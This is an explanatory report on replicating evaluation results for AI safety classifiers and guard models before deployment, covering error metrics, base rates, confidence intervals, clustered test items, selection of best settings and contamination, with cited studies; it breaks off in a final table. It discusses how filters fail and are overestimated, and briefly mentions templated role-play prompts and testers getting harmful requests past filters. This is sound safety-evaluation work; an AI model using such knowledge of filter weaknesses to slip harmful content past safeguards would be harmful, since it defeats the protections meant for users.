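# Replicating Evaluation Results for AI Safety Classifiers Before Deployment

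## What a claim about a safety classifier says and what repeating its test means

A safety classifier, or filter, is a model that labels content as allowed or disallowed so that a system can block it, flag it or let it through. Companies that run chatbots and other AI services place classifiers around the main model to stop requests and answers that break their rules, such as threats, instructions for violent crime or sexual material involving minors. Before a company switches a classifier on, it usually tests it on items whose correct labels are known and counts the errors. The company then uses the result as a reason to deploy the classifier, and sometimes to relax another safeguard. Replicating such an evaluation means testing the same claim again with newly collected data or a separately built procedure. Whether the second test confirms the first depends on exactly what the first one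 claimed, and published claims often don't make that clear.

### Where classifiers sit and how people measure them

An input filter checks the user's request before the main model answers it. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A monitor checks the same traffic during or after the exchange and flags content for human review or later action, such as closing an account, without delaying the exchange. The same software can do all three jobs, but its error rates will differ between them because requests and answers are different kinds of text, and a harmless-looking request can lead to a harmful answer.

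Many classifiers are small models with this single task. A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to act as a safety classifier for another model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open-weight models that read a written policy along with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. OpenAI acknowledges that dedicated classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still do better, and that reasoning over every item is slow and expensive. The company therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers internally to choose which content its own reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, will assess. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs asynchronously, so the user does not have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene.

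Test results are harder to interpret when a fast stage decides which content a slow stage checks. Suppose the fast stage forwards 90% of the harmful content and the slow stage catches 95% of what it receives. The pair then catches 85.5%, but a test of the slow stage alone will show 95%.

Most classifiers return a score, and the operator sets a threshold: a score above it counts as a positive, that is, as disallowed content. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and also fewer catches. The usual measures are these:

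- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of disallowed items that the classifier catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of allowed items that the classifier wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact disallowed.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR/(P + R). It is high only when both are high.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is in fact disallowed.
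- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises every threshold at once. The ROC, or receiver operating characteristic, curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen disallowed item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen allowed one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin.

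Precision and F1, unlike recall, the false positive rate and AUC, depend on the proportion of disallowed items in the test set. That proportion is rarely the same as in real traffic.

### A worked example

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its input filter has a recall of 95%. The developer's test measured a false positive rate of 1%, but a second test measured 3%.

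| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless requests flagged, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| All flags | 10,940 | 30,920 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 3.1% |

Even on the developer's own figures, more than nine flags in ten are false alarms. The reason is the base rate. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

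precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f),

and when b is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first. For half of the flags to be correct at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to flagged requests. If they are blocked, the service wrongly refuses 9,990 requests a day at the lower false-alarm rate, or 29,970 at the higher. If they go to a human reviewer, the reviewer reads between eleven and twelve items for each harmful one at the lower rate, and about 33 at the higher. If they go to a slower and better classifier, either rate may be tolerable.

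A conventional test set would barely show the difference. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the filter with the 1% false positive rate gets an F1 of 96.9% and the filter with the 3% rate gets 96.0%. On the service's real traffic, their F1 scores are about 16% and 6%. AUC doesn't help much either, because it includes thresholds with false positive rates that no operator would accept. Two classifiers with equal AUC can differ widely in recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

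### What "catches 95% of harmful prompts" leaves out

The sentence gives only a recall. A filter that flags everything catches 100% of harmful prompts, so the claim also needs the corresponding false positive rate. It must also state the population, label policy, threshold, software version and uncertainty.

The population is the set of requests that the test items represent. A description of it covers the service, the languages, whether the requests come from ordinary users or people trying to get past the filter, and how the testers found the harmful items. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, finding 400 harmful requests would require labeling about 400,000 random ones. Testers therefore tend to write harmful items themselves or take them from requests that an older filter flagged. A set drawn from flagged requests contains few that the older filter missed, so recall on that set will look better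 than recall in service.

The label policy is the written set of rules for marking test items as allowed or disallowed. A novelist's question about poisons may be fine under one company's rules and forbidden under another's, so flagging it would be a false alarm in one test and a correct detection in the other. A developer can make either recall or the false positive rate alone look good by moving the threshold, so both figures have to come from the same setting. For a guard model, the setting also includes the wording of the policy in the prompt and the amount of reasoning. The version has to be exact because an operator can change a hosted model without changing its name. Uncertainty includes, at a minimum, the sampling error from testing on a limited number of items.

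The gpt-oss-safeguard results show how much these details can change a score. The larger of the two models reached an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, 3.1 points above gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model. On ToxicChat, a public benchmark of user queries to an open-source chatbot, it reached 79.3%, 1.7 points below gpt-5-thinking. It scored 46.3% on an internal test that counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every one of several policies. OpenAI used its internal policies for the 2022 dataset and a short hand-written prompt for ToxicChat, so these figures can't show whether the change in items or the change in instructions moved the score.

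For these two datasets the company reports only F1, without the recall, the false positive rate, the threshold or an uncertainty interval, though it notes that one of the differences is not statistically significant. A buyer can't tell from F1 alone how much harmful content a classifier misses. An F1 of 82.9% could mean 95% recall and 73.5% precision, or 73.5% recall and 95% precision. The classifier would miss 5% of the harmful items in the first case and 26.5% in the second.

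*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar claim about a whole model, that it "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. To check this claim, a reader needs the prompt set, the protocol for judging answers, a version identifier and the scoring rubric. According to the paper, the prompt set typically stays private, the instructions to raters are missing and nobody explains the threshold. This is a position paper addressed to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and it gives no count to support this description of the field. However, its proposed remedy is concrete enough to apply to classifiers. Authors would state which system they tested (such as a training checkpoint or the production configuration), in what environment, with which parts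 of the pipeline switched on, and with what uncertainty.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a study that Congress requested, gives a more general list of what to report. Besides methods, exclusions and uncertainty, it asks researchers to discuss which features of their method others could vary without affecting the result and which must stay the same. This may be the most useful item for anyone planning a second test, because it distinguishes a fair repeat from a test of something else.

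A fuller version of the claim, with invented figures, might read as follows. Version 2.3 of the filter, applied to user requests at a threshold of 0.7, caught 380 of 400 disallowed English-language requests (95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 92.4% to 96.7%) and flagged 16 of 1,600 allowed ones (1%, interval 0.6% to 1.6%). Both groups came from the service's traffic in March, and two annotators labelled them under version 4 of the company's content policy. With this much detail, another team could try to repeat the test and would know if they had failed to reproduce the result.

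### Rerun, reproduction and replication

In a rerun, a team repeats its own test with the same materials. In a reproduction, a different team repeats the test with the original data and procedure. In a replication, a team tests the same claim with newly collected data or a separately built procedure.

Other writers use these words differently, sometimes in opposite senses. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could accurately tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences,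 so a computing paper from before that year may say "replicated" where ACM would now say "reproduced".

Under ACM's current terms, reproduction and replication both require a different team. An independent group reproduces a result by obtaining it with the original author's artifacts, meaning the study's software, scripts and datasets. The group replicates the result by obtaining it with artifacts it has developed "completely independently". ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses "repeatability" for what this report calls a rerun, meaning that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.

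The National Academies define reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. They define replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data.

*Stability is Stable* (2023), a theoretical paper on learning algorithms, treats the two bodies' definitions as agreeing. In its reading of both, a second group uses the same input data in a reproduction and may use different data and methods in a replication. This is broadly right, but it omits two differences between the definitions that matter for classifiers.

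The National Academies and ACM differ on who can carry out a replication. The National Academies explicitly allow the same investigators in the same laboratory to do it. A developer that collects fresh prompts and tests its own filter on them has therefore attempted a replication by their definition, but this work would not earn either of ACM's badges.

The definitions also differ on materials. The National Academies requires new data, while ACM requires independent artifacts, including code. An outside team that gathers new prompts but scores the answers with the developer's scripts meets the National Academies' condition but not ACM's. A team that writes its own scoring code and runs it on the original prompts fits neither definition of replication well. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses a looser definition, a different team using different code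 "and/or" data, which includes both of these teams but still excludes the developer. The broad sense of replication given above covers both teams and the developer, so anyone who reports a replication has to add who ran it and what they changed.

The National Academies also define generalizability, the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations. If a filter catches 95% of harmful English requests and an outside team finds that it catches 70% of harmful Swahili ones, the English claim is still correct, but it doesn't generalize to Swahili. An operator with Swahili-speaking users needs to know that limit as much as the English result.

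### Which errors each kind of repeat can reveal

| Kind of repeat | What changes | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing on purpose | Random variation between runs; an unrecorded manual step; a hosted model that has changed since the first test | Bugs, wrong labels, unrepresentative test items |
| Reproduction | The team | Missing files or instructions; misreported figures; bugs and leaked test data, if the team inspects the materials | Wrong labels and unrepresentative items that the team accepts as given |
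| Replication with new data | The test items | Luck in the first sample; contamination, meaning overlap between the test items and the data used for training or tuning; items unlike real traffic | Bugs in shared scoring code; a faulty label policy that both tests follow |
| Replication with a separately built procedure | The scoring code, the labelling or the whole design | Bugs; results that depend on one way of scoring or labelling | Flaws in the original items, if the team keeps them |

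A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold should give almost the same numbers on every rerun, and if it does not, something is wrong with the set-up. Results for guard models that generate text with some randomness will vary more. The variation can be very large when developers also retrain the classifier. Desai and colleagues describe an experiment by Pham and others (2020) in which sixteen training runs of one small neural network, with identical settings but different random seeds, produced accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. This experiment provides little evidence about the stability of a finished filter, but it does mean that test results for one trained version may not hold for the next, even when both are trained with the same settings.

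Close agreement between reruns is weak evidence that the figure is right. An unnoticed error in the code will produce the same wrong result each time, as the National Academies point out, and so will a mislabelled test item.

Reproduction often fails before anyone can check the results. Collberg and Proebsting (2016), whose work Desai and colleagues summarise, tried only to run the code from 601 papers on computer systems. They succeeded for 32.3% of the papers when they had little time and could not ask the author, and for 54.0% when they had ample time and the author's help. These were systems papers from a decade ago, and the rate for classifier tests today may be quite different, but Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the same obstacle, undocumented detail, in safety claims.

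When outsiders get the code to run, the value of their work depends on what they check. Desai and colleagues argue that a different team rerunning the same code adds essentially nothing to the original team's rerun, and they reserve the word "reproduction" for work that examines whether the implementation is correct. This goes a little far, because an outside run does at least rule out a misreported figure or a step that existed only on the developer's machine. But it cannot show that the prompts resembled real traffic, so a company that takes "independently reproduced" to mean "independently shown to work" is mistaken.

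Desai and colleagues also distinguish direct replication, which keeps the experiment's design but varies its implementation, from conceptual replication, which tests the same hypothesis with a new design. For a filter, running a fresh set of labelled prompts through new code would be a direct replication. Paying skilled testers to get harmful requests past the filter in a live service, and counting their successes, would be a conceptual one. When results conflict, Desai and colleagues would generally give precedence to the more demanding kind of replication.

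That is a reasonable default for classifiers, provided that both tests address the same claim, but often the claims differ slightly. If a replication finds 80% recall where the developer reported 95%, the second team may have applied a stricter label policy or used a newer version of the filter. The National Academies warn that one failed replication does not conclusively refute a result, and that one success does not guarantee it. The second team therefore has to record every part of the claim it changed, or no one can trace the disagreement to a cause.

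Replicators must also decide how close two results must be. An earlier version of ACM's badging rules required only that results agree within a tolerance acceptable for the type of experiment, and that any differences leave the paper's main claims unchanged. The National Academies prefer to describe the degree to which one result replicates another, and their study advises against requiring both results to be statistically significant. For a safety filter, a tolerance in percentage points can mislead. In the worked example, a two-point rise in the false positive rate, from 1% to 3%, adds 19,980 false alarms a day, while a two-point fall in recall, from 95% to 93%, adds 20 missed requests. Which matters more depends on what the requests are and what the operator does with flagged ones.

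### Which claims are important enough to repeat

Nobody can repeat every test, and many results do not warrant it. A claim about a classifier is important when a different answer would change a decision to deploy the classifier, to rely on it against a certain kind of harm, or to drop another protection because the classifier is thought to make it unnecessary.

Vishwarupe and colleagues make much the same distinction. They apply stricter rules to a paper's claim if the abstract, conclusion or policy implications argue for a deployment decision, or argue that a threshold has been crossed or a mitigation is adequate. Benchmark scores reported without such a conclusion are exempt from those rules. An F1 of 79.3% that only describes performance in a table of results would therefore come under the stricter rules if a memo used it to recommend buying the filter.

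Dropping another protection deserves particular care. In the worked example the filter misses 50 harmful requests a day. Suppose that the main model, by its own training, refuses 80% of those, so that 10 get an answer. If the developer loosens the model's refusals because "the filter catches 95%", all 50 get through, and if the true recall is 90%, 100 do. The model's refusals had kept an error in the recall figure from doing much damage, and without them the whole error reaches users. (The 80% is generous, too. Requests that slip past a filter may well be the ones that a model also fails to recognise.)

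The National Academies list other reasons to fund a replication, including potential bias in the original study (for instance, from its funding source), a weakness in its design, or a result that is surprising given earlier evidence. A developer's test of its own product has potential for bias almost by definition. The Academies also advise anyone making policy or personal decisions to be wary of basing a serious decision on a single study, however promising.

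A decision based on an important claim usually depends on one figure in it. If the reviewers in the example can read 12,000 flags a day, they can handle the 10,940 flags the filter raises at a false positive rate of 1%, but not the 12,938 it raises at 1.2%. The interval for this rate in the specimen claim above, 0.6% to 1.6%, is too wide to show whether they can cope. A repeat that measured recall to the nearest tenth of a point instead would be wasted effort.

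## How far one test result can be trusted

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 200 harmful prompts and the filter catches 190 of them. Even if the prompts are of the right kind, the labels are correct and the scoring code works, the measured recall of 95% can be several points above the filter's recall in service. A different set of 200 prompts would have given a different figure. The prompts may also be so similar that they provide less information than 200 unrelated ones would. The developer may have tried many settings and reported the best, and the filter may give different answers to the same prompt. A reader who knows how the developer ran the test can roughly estimate the size of each of these errors.

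### Sampling error

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed share p̂, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for n items. For 190 of 200 prompts caught, this gives 92.0% to 98.0%. The formula fails near 0% and 100%, which is where a good filter's error rates lie. If the filter had caught all 200 prompts, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that the result has no uncertainty.

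The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true recall p for which the observed share is at most 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error worked out from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a filter catches 190 of 200 harmful requests in a test, the 95% Wilson interval for its true catch rate is (0.9596 ± 0.0317) / 1.0192, or 91.0% to 97.3%. On a service that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, the filter might therefore miss between 27 and 90 of them, compared with 50 if the true catch rate were exactly 95%.

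Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated tests of 3 to 100 items with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one did well at every size. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations and also recommends Wilson for pass/fail results on 15 to 100 items. Readers often have no interval to assess, since in one count that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

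An interval for F1 needs a different method because F1 isn't a share of items. Bowyer and colleagues suggest starting from the four counts behind it: disallowed items caught, disallowed items missed, false alarms and allowed items let through. The evaluator adds one to each count and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The evaluator then draws a few thousand plausible sets of true shares from that distribution, computes F1 for each set and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the F1 values. This takes a few lines of code, so the lack of a standard formula doesn't justify publishing an F1 without an interval.

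A perfect score calls for extra caution. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives q of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. No misses in 300 trials is therefore still consistent with a miss rate of about 1%, or ten missed requests a day on the service above. The Wilson interval for the same result reaches 1.3%, because it leaves 2.5% of the risk at each end instead of 5% at one. The limit is much higher for small tests. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how three chatbots respond to one scenario, used 30 trials per condition, so the Wilson interval for a behaviour that never appeared in a condition reaches 11.4%.

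To support a claim that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, a developer needs to test it on about 3,000 harmful requests with no misses. At the base rate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier, finding that many means labelling about three million random requests. A claim that the filter wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests is much easier to check, because almost any sample of traffic contains 3,000 harmless requests.

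### Items that resemble one another

These calculations all assume that the test items are independent, but often they aren't. Test writers tend to produce prompts in batches by writing a template, such as a role-play in which a retired burglar advises a beginner, and filling in ten different requests. If the filter recognises the role-play, it will probably catch all ten, and if it doesn't, it may miss most of them. A developer therefore learns less from these ten results than from ten unrelated ones.

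The design effect measures the loss. For clusters of m items each,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two items from the same cluster. It is 0 if the template makes no difference, and 1 if the filter always catches either all of a template's prompts or none. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

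Suppose the 200 harmful prompts came from 20 templates, with ten prompts from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the test is about as informative as one with 54 independent prompts. Using 54 instead of 200 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to between 85.7% and 98.4%, roughly twice its former width. Writing more variants of the same templates hardly helps. With 100 prompts from each of the 20 templates, the 2,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 65 independent ones, and no number of variants could raise that above 67 (20 divided by 0.3). But 200 prompts from 100 templates, with two from each, would be equivalent to about 154.

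The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and a developer has to estimate ρ from the actual test results. Published corrections for language-model tests can be larger than the one here. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item are more than three times the usual ones. A factor of three corresponds to a design effect of nine, which would reduce 200 items to 22. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing games, intervals that allow for shared prompts and game histories are a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. Neither source tested a safety filter, so they indicate only roughly how large the effect can be.

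Correcting for clusters is also less reliable when there are few of them. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests and found that on small datasets even Miller's adjusted interval contained the true value less often than it should. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly gave intervals that contained the true value as often as intended at every dataset size. The interval from 85.7% to 98.4% is therefore a rough guide, and an outsider can compute it only if the developer reports which prompts share a template.

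### Picking the best of many settings

Before reporting a result, a developer usually tries several thresholds, policy wordings, levels of reasoning or versions of the filter. Suppose there are 20 settings, all with a true recall of 90%, and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. Each score has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest will be on average about 1.87 standard errors above 90%, or about 94%, even though that setting is no better than the other 19.

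In practice the developer would probably test all 20 settings on the same 200 prompts. A prompt that is hard for one setting is likely to be hard for the others, so the scores rise and fall together and the highest is less likely to be far above the rest. If r is the correlation between the settings' errors, the winner's excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.8, the winner would score a little under 92%.

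An ordinary confidence interval does not account for picking the best-scoring of several settings, because its formula is valid only if the developer chose the setting before seeing the scores. If a setting chosen in advance has a true value of 90%, the chance that its whole Wilson interval lies above 90% is under 2%. If the developer instead picks the best of 20 such settings with independent errors, the chance is about 29%.

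A setting's score is its true recall plus some luck, so a developer who picks the highest score probably picks a setting that had good luck on those 200 prompts. That luck doesn't carry over to new prompts, where the setting's expected score is 90% again. If the settings do differ in quality, the winner will probably be better than average, but its winning score will still tend to overstate its recall. A fall from 94% to 90% on new prompts is therefore expected, and it doesn't mean that the filter has got worse or that the developer cheated.

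Researchers who compare whole language models face the same problem. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates the best performance available from 21 models on 16 benchmarks, and it corrects for the overestimate that comes from taking the highest of several noisy scores. For most developers, a simpler remedy is to choose the setting on one set of prompts and report its score on another. NAAIMES, an international network of public AI-testing bodies, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to look at a handful of items first, use 70–80% of the items for tuning and keep 20–30% for the final figure. It calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. The guidance is about measuring what models can do and excludes the testing of safeguards, but tuning and reporting on the same data inflates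 a filter's score in the same way.

A developer who applies the split to 1,000 harmful prompts will base the published recall on only 200 to 300 of them, so it will have more sampling error than if all 1,000 were used. NAAIMES adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

### Variation between runs and between items

Some of the variation comes from the filter itself. Software generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. In training, the seed can determine the order of the examples and the initial values of newly added weights. When a guard model writes out its reasoning, the seed affects its choice of words, which can change the verdict. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it choose the most likely word every time, which removes most of this variation. NAAIMES warns that some remains, for instance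 because a provider processes requests in batches whose composition changes. This can cause small rounding differences that change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses.

Suppose a guard model always catches 180 of the 200 harmful prompts and catches each of the other 20 half the time. It will catch 190 on average, but most single runs will fall between 186 and 194. Running every prompt ten times and averaging the results removes most of that spread. How much this improves the developer's estimate depends on what the recall figure is supposed to describe.

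Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make this distinction precise. In their report, number AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they define benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. The guard model in the example has these approximate margins of error, if the same 90:10 mix of easy and borderline prompts holds in the wider class:

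| Quantity | One run per prompt | Ten runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on these 200 prompts | ±2.2 points | ±0.7 points |
| Recall on all prompts of this kind | ±3.0 points | ±2.2 points |

Even with unlimited runs, the second margin would stay at about 2.1 points because it also depends on which 200 prompts the developer chose. A conventional classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold, for example, catches the same 190 prompts on every run. Its recall on the 200 prompts is exactly 95%, and the only uncertainty is about its recall on untested prompts. An operator whose users will write their own prompts needs the wider margin.

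Keller and colleagues applied the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy to 22 language models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. The simple standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, though more runs per question could reduce it.

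The report also uses a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together and treats the difficulties as draws from a larger population. The regression gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required extra assumptions about the data. It can also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to any single question were more consistent, but their scores varied more from question to question. A filter's developer could use the same analysis to decide whether to add more runs or more prompts. NIST tried it on general language models answering questions, so its benefit for filters still needs testing.

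Retraining a filter on the same data can change its test results, and repeated runs of the finished filter don't measure that variation. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3, Meta's open guard model, five times on the same 480 labelled items, with a different seed each time. On a held-out test of 2,820 items, the five versions had recalls between 80.3% and 85.2% and false positive rates between 6.5% and 8.5%. Only one version met the study's limit of 6.92% for the false positive rate.

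### A classifier that passed one check and failed another

The same study includes an unusually clear case of sampling error reversing a decision. Sandoval and Topcu describe a maintenance system for filters whose traffic changes over time. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system attempts a small repair and accepts it only if results on held-out items stay close to those from before the change. This check is for keeping a filter in service rather than releasing it for the first time, although a release test could use the same rule. At the start of the deployment, recall was 81.05% and the false positive rate was 1.92%. The check allows each rate to worsen by up to five percentage points, so recall must be at least 76.05% and the false positive rate at most 6.92%. It compares the measured rates with these limits and ignores the intervals around those rates.

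Sandoval and Topcu applied this standard to the unrepaired Llama-Guard-3 on two separate sets of items with the same traffic mix.

| Test set | Disallowed items | Caught | Recall (95% interval) | False positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,820 items | 573 | 438 | 76.4% (72.8% to 79.7%) | 4.7% | Pass |
| 300 items | 47 | 34 | 72.3% (58.2% to 83.1%) | 3.2% | Fail |

Recall on the set of 300 labelled items depends only on the 47 disallowed ones, each worth 2.13 percentage points. The filter needed to catch 36 of them and caught 34. On the large set it needed to catch 436 and caught 438, so it failed the small test and passed the large one by two items each. Both intervals contain the required 76.05%, so neither test establishes whether the filter's true recall meets the standard. The large test gives a much tighter lower bound, making a recall below about 73% implausible, while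 the small test is compatible with 60%. If the true recall is 76.4%, a test with 47 disallowed items would fail the filter about 43% of the time.

A small test can also lead to extra work. In this episode, the system attempted a repair thirteen times and used all 3,720 available labels without passing the gate. Sandoval and Topcu then retrained the classifier itself. They later found that the original classifier with a repair layer fell one item short on the 300-item set but passed on the large one, with a recall of 78.4%. They attribute the recorded failure to the coarseness of the small set and acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that retraining was necessary.

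The gate can also accept a repair that passes by luck. The normal procedure tests up to four successive repairs on the same 300 items, where the standard error of recall is between 3 and 7 points, about as large as the five-point tolerance. Of 100 simulated episodes, 79 ended in an accepted repair, 64 of them at the first attempt. Some of the other 15 may have passed because a later attempt was luckier, though using the same items for every attempt in an episode limits how much luck can vary between attempts.

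### What a larger test can fix

A larger first test reduces ordinary sampling error, but a developer needs about four times as many items to halve the width of an interval. Catching 760 of 800 independent prompts, for example, gives a 95% interval from 93.3% to 96.3%. For recall, the additional items have to be disallowed ones, and if prompts come in clusters, they also have to come from new templates. Running each prompt several times deals with random variation in a guard model's answers. To measure variation between training seeds, the developer has to train and test several versions.

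A larger test set also reduces, but does not eliminate, the inflation that comes from picking the best-scoring setting. With 2,000 prompts instead of 200, the best of the 20 identical settings would score a little over 91% on average, instead of 94%. Some inflation remains as long as the developer uses the same prompts to choose the setting and to produce its published score, and it grows as the developer tries more settings. Removing it requires scoring the chosen setting on prompts that were not used to choose it. The developer can set these aside at the start, provided that nobody adjusts the filter after seeing the result.

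Other errors don't shrink as the test grows. Prompts chosen because an older filter flagged them stay unrepresentative however many there are, and a consistent labelling mistake or a bug in the scoring code also persists. Finding these errors takes a separate test, with items collected another way, new labels or newly written scoring code.

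## Repeating the test on new data

Developers usually get the first published score for a filter by holding back part of their data. They collect labelled items, shuffle them, train the filter on perhaps 80% and test it on the rest. A high score on these held-back items may not show that the filter will handle new requests well, because shuffling spreads the peculiarities of the collection evenly over both parts. If the collection contains near-copies, some will land on each side of the split. If its harmful items share a telltale format, the harmful test items will have that format too. If the collection is unlike the service's traffic, the test set will also be unlike it. Splitting the same data in a different way does not fix these problems.

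### How a held-out test can hide a failure

Contamination is overlap between test items and training or tuning data. It can happen within a developer's own collection, when versions of the same prompt end up in both the training and test sets. It can also happen when someone tests a filter on a public benchmark whose prompts the developer has already trained on, perhaps unknowingly. Suppose a filter catches 80% of unfamiliar harmful prompts and 99% of those it has seen in some form during training. If 40% of the test prompts overlap with the training data, the measured recall is 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 80%, or 87.6%. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem because reworded copies remain. Prompts written after the developer froze the training data give a fairly direct check, as long as they aren't just reworded older ones.

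A source shortcut can inflate a filter's score even when the training and test data don't overlap. If a developer takes every harmful item from a set of one-line demands and every harmless item from office emails, a filter can score close to 100% by recognising emails, but it will let a harmful email through.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a held-out score can overstate a classifier's performance on a new source. Fomin combined 18 datasets, most of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. Together they contained about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that compute a score from a language model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. A probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data. Fomin then trained the probe on all but one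 dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC over all the left-out prompts was 0.912. Across four language models, this method gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than ordinary cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of the same sources.

The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of held-out harmless emails from the energy company Enron when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had trained on none. Leaving Mosscap, a dataset of malicious prompts, out of training lowered recall on it from 99.5% to 79.4%. For another dataset, Safeguard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Because the size of the drop varies so much between datasets, an operator can't get a realistic score by subtracting a standard amount from the held-out one.

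It is less clear that shortcuts caused the gap. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using the language model's internal features, so those features contained the information needed for a shortcut. But when Fomin disabled 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that these features explain the drop. The left-out datasets may also contain kinds of attack missing from the probe's training data. In addition, the pooled AUC mixes scores from separately trained probes that may use different scales, which could lower it even if each probe ranked the prompts in its own test well.

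Sifat, Akter and colleagues (October 2026) give a clearer example in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, a study of walking measurements from 133 people, 65 of whom had Parkinson's disease. One site had recorded only patients, another only people without the disease, and a third had recorded both. No person appeared in both the training and the test data. A model trained on the walking measurements had an AUC of 0.882, but a model given only the recording site reached 0.955. Within the mixed site, which had 35 participants, the walking model's AUC was 0.668, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.836. That interval includes 0.5, which is chance level, so the study can't establish whether the model detects the disease or merely the recording site. A filter's developer can easily run the same check by counting the allowed and disallowed items from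 each source and measuring how well the source alone predicts the label.

The test population can also differ from the population the classifier handles in use. Contamination and shortcuts inflate a score even for the kind of content the test is supposed to represent. With a population mismatch, the score may be accurate for the test population and still be a poor measure of performance in use. Repeating the test on fresh data from the original source will then confirm the score without revealing the mismatch.

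| Data for the repeat | Contamination | Source shortcut | Population unlike the service's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items from the same collection | Usually hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
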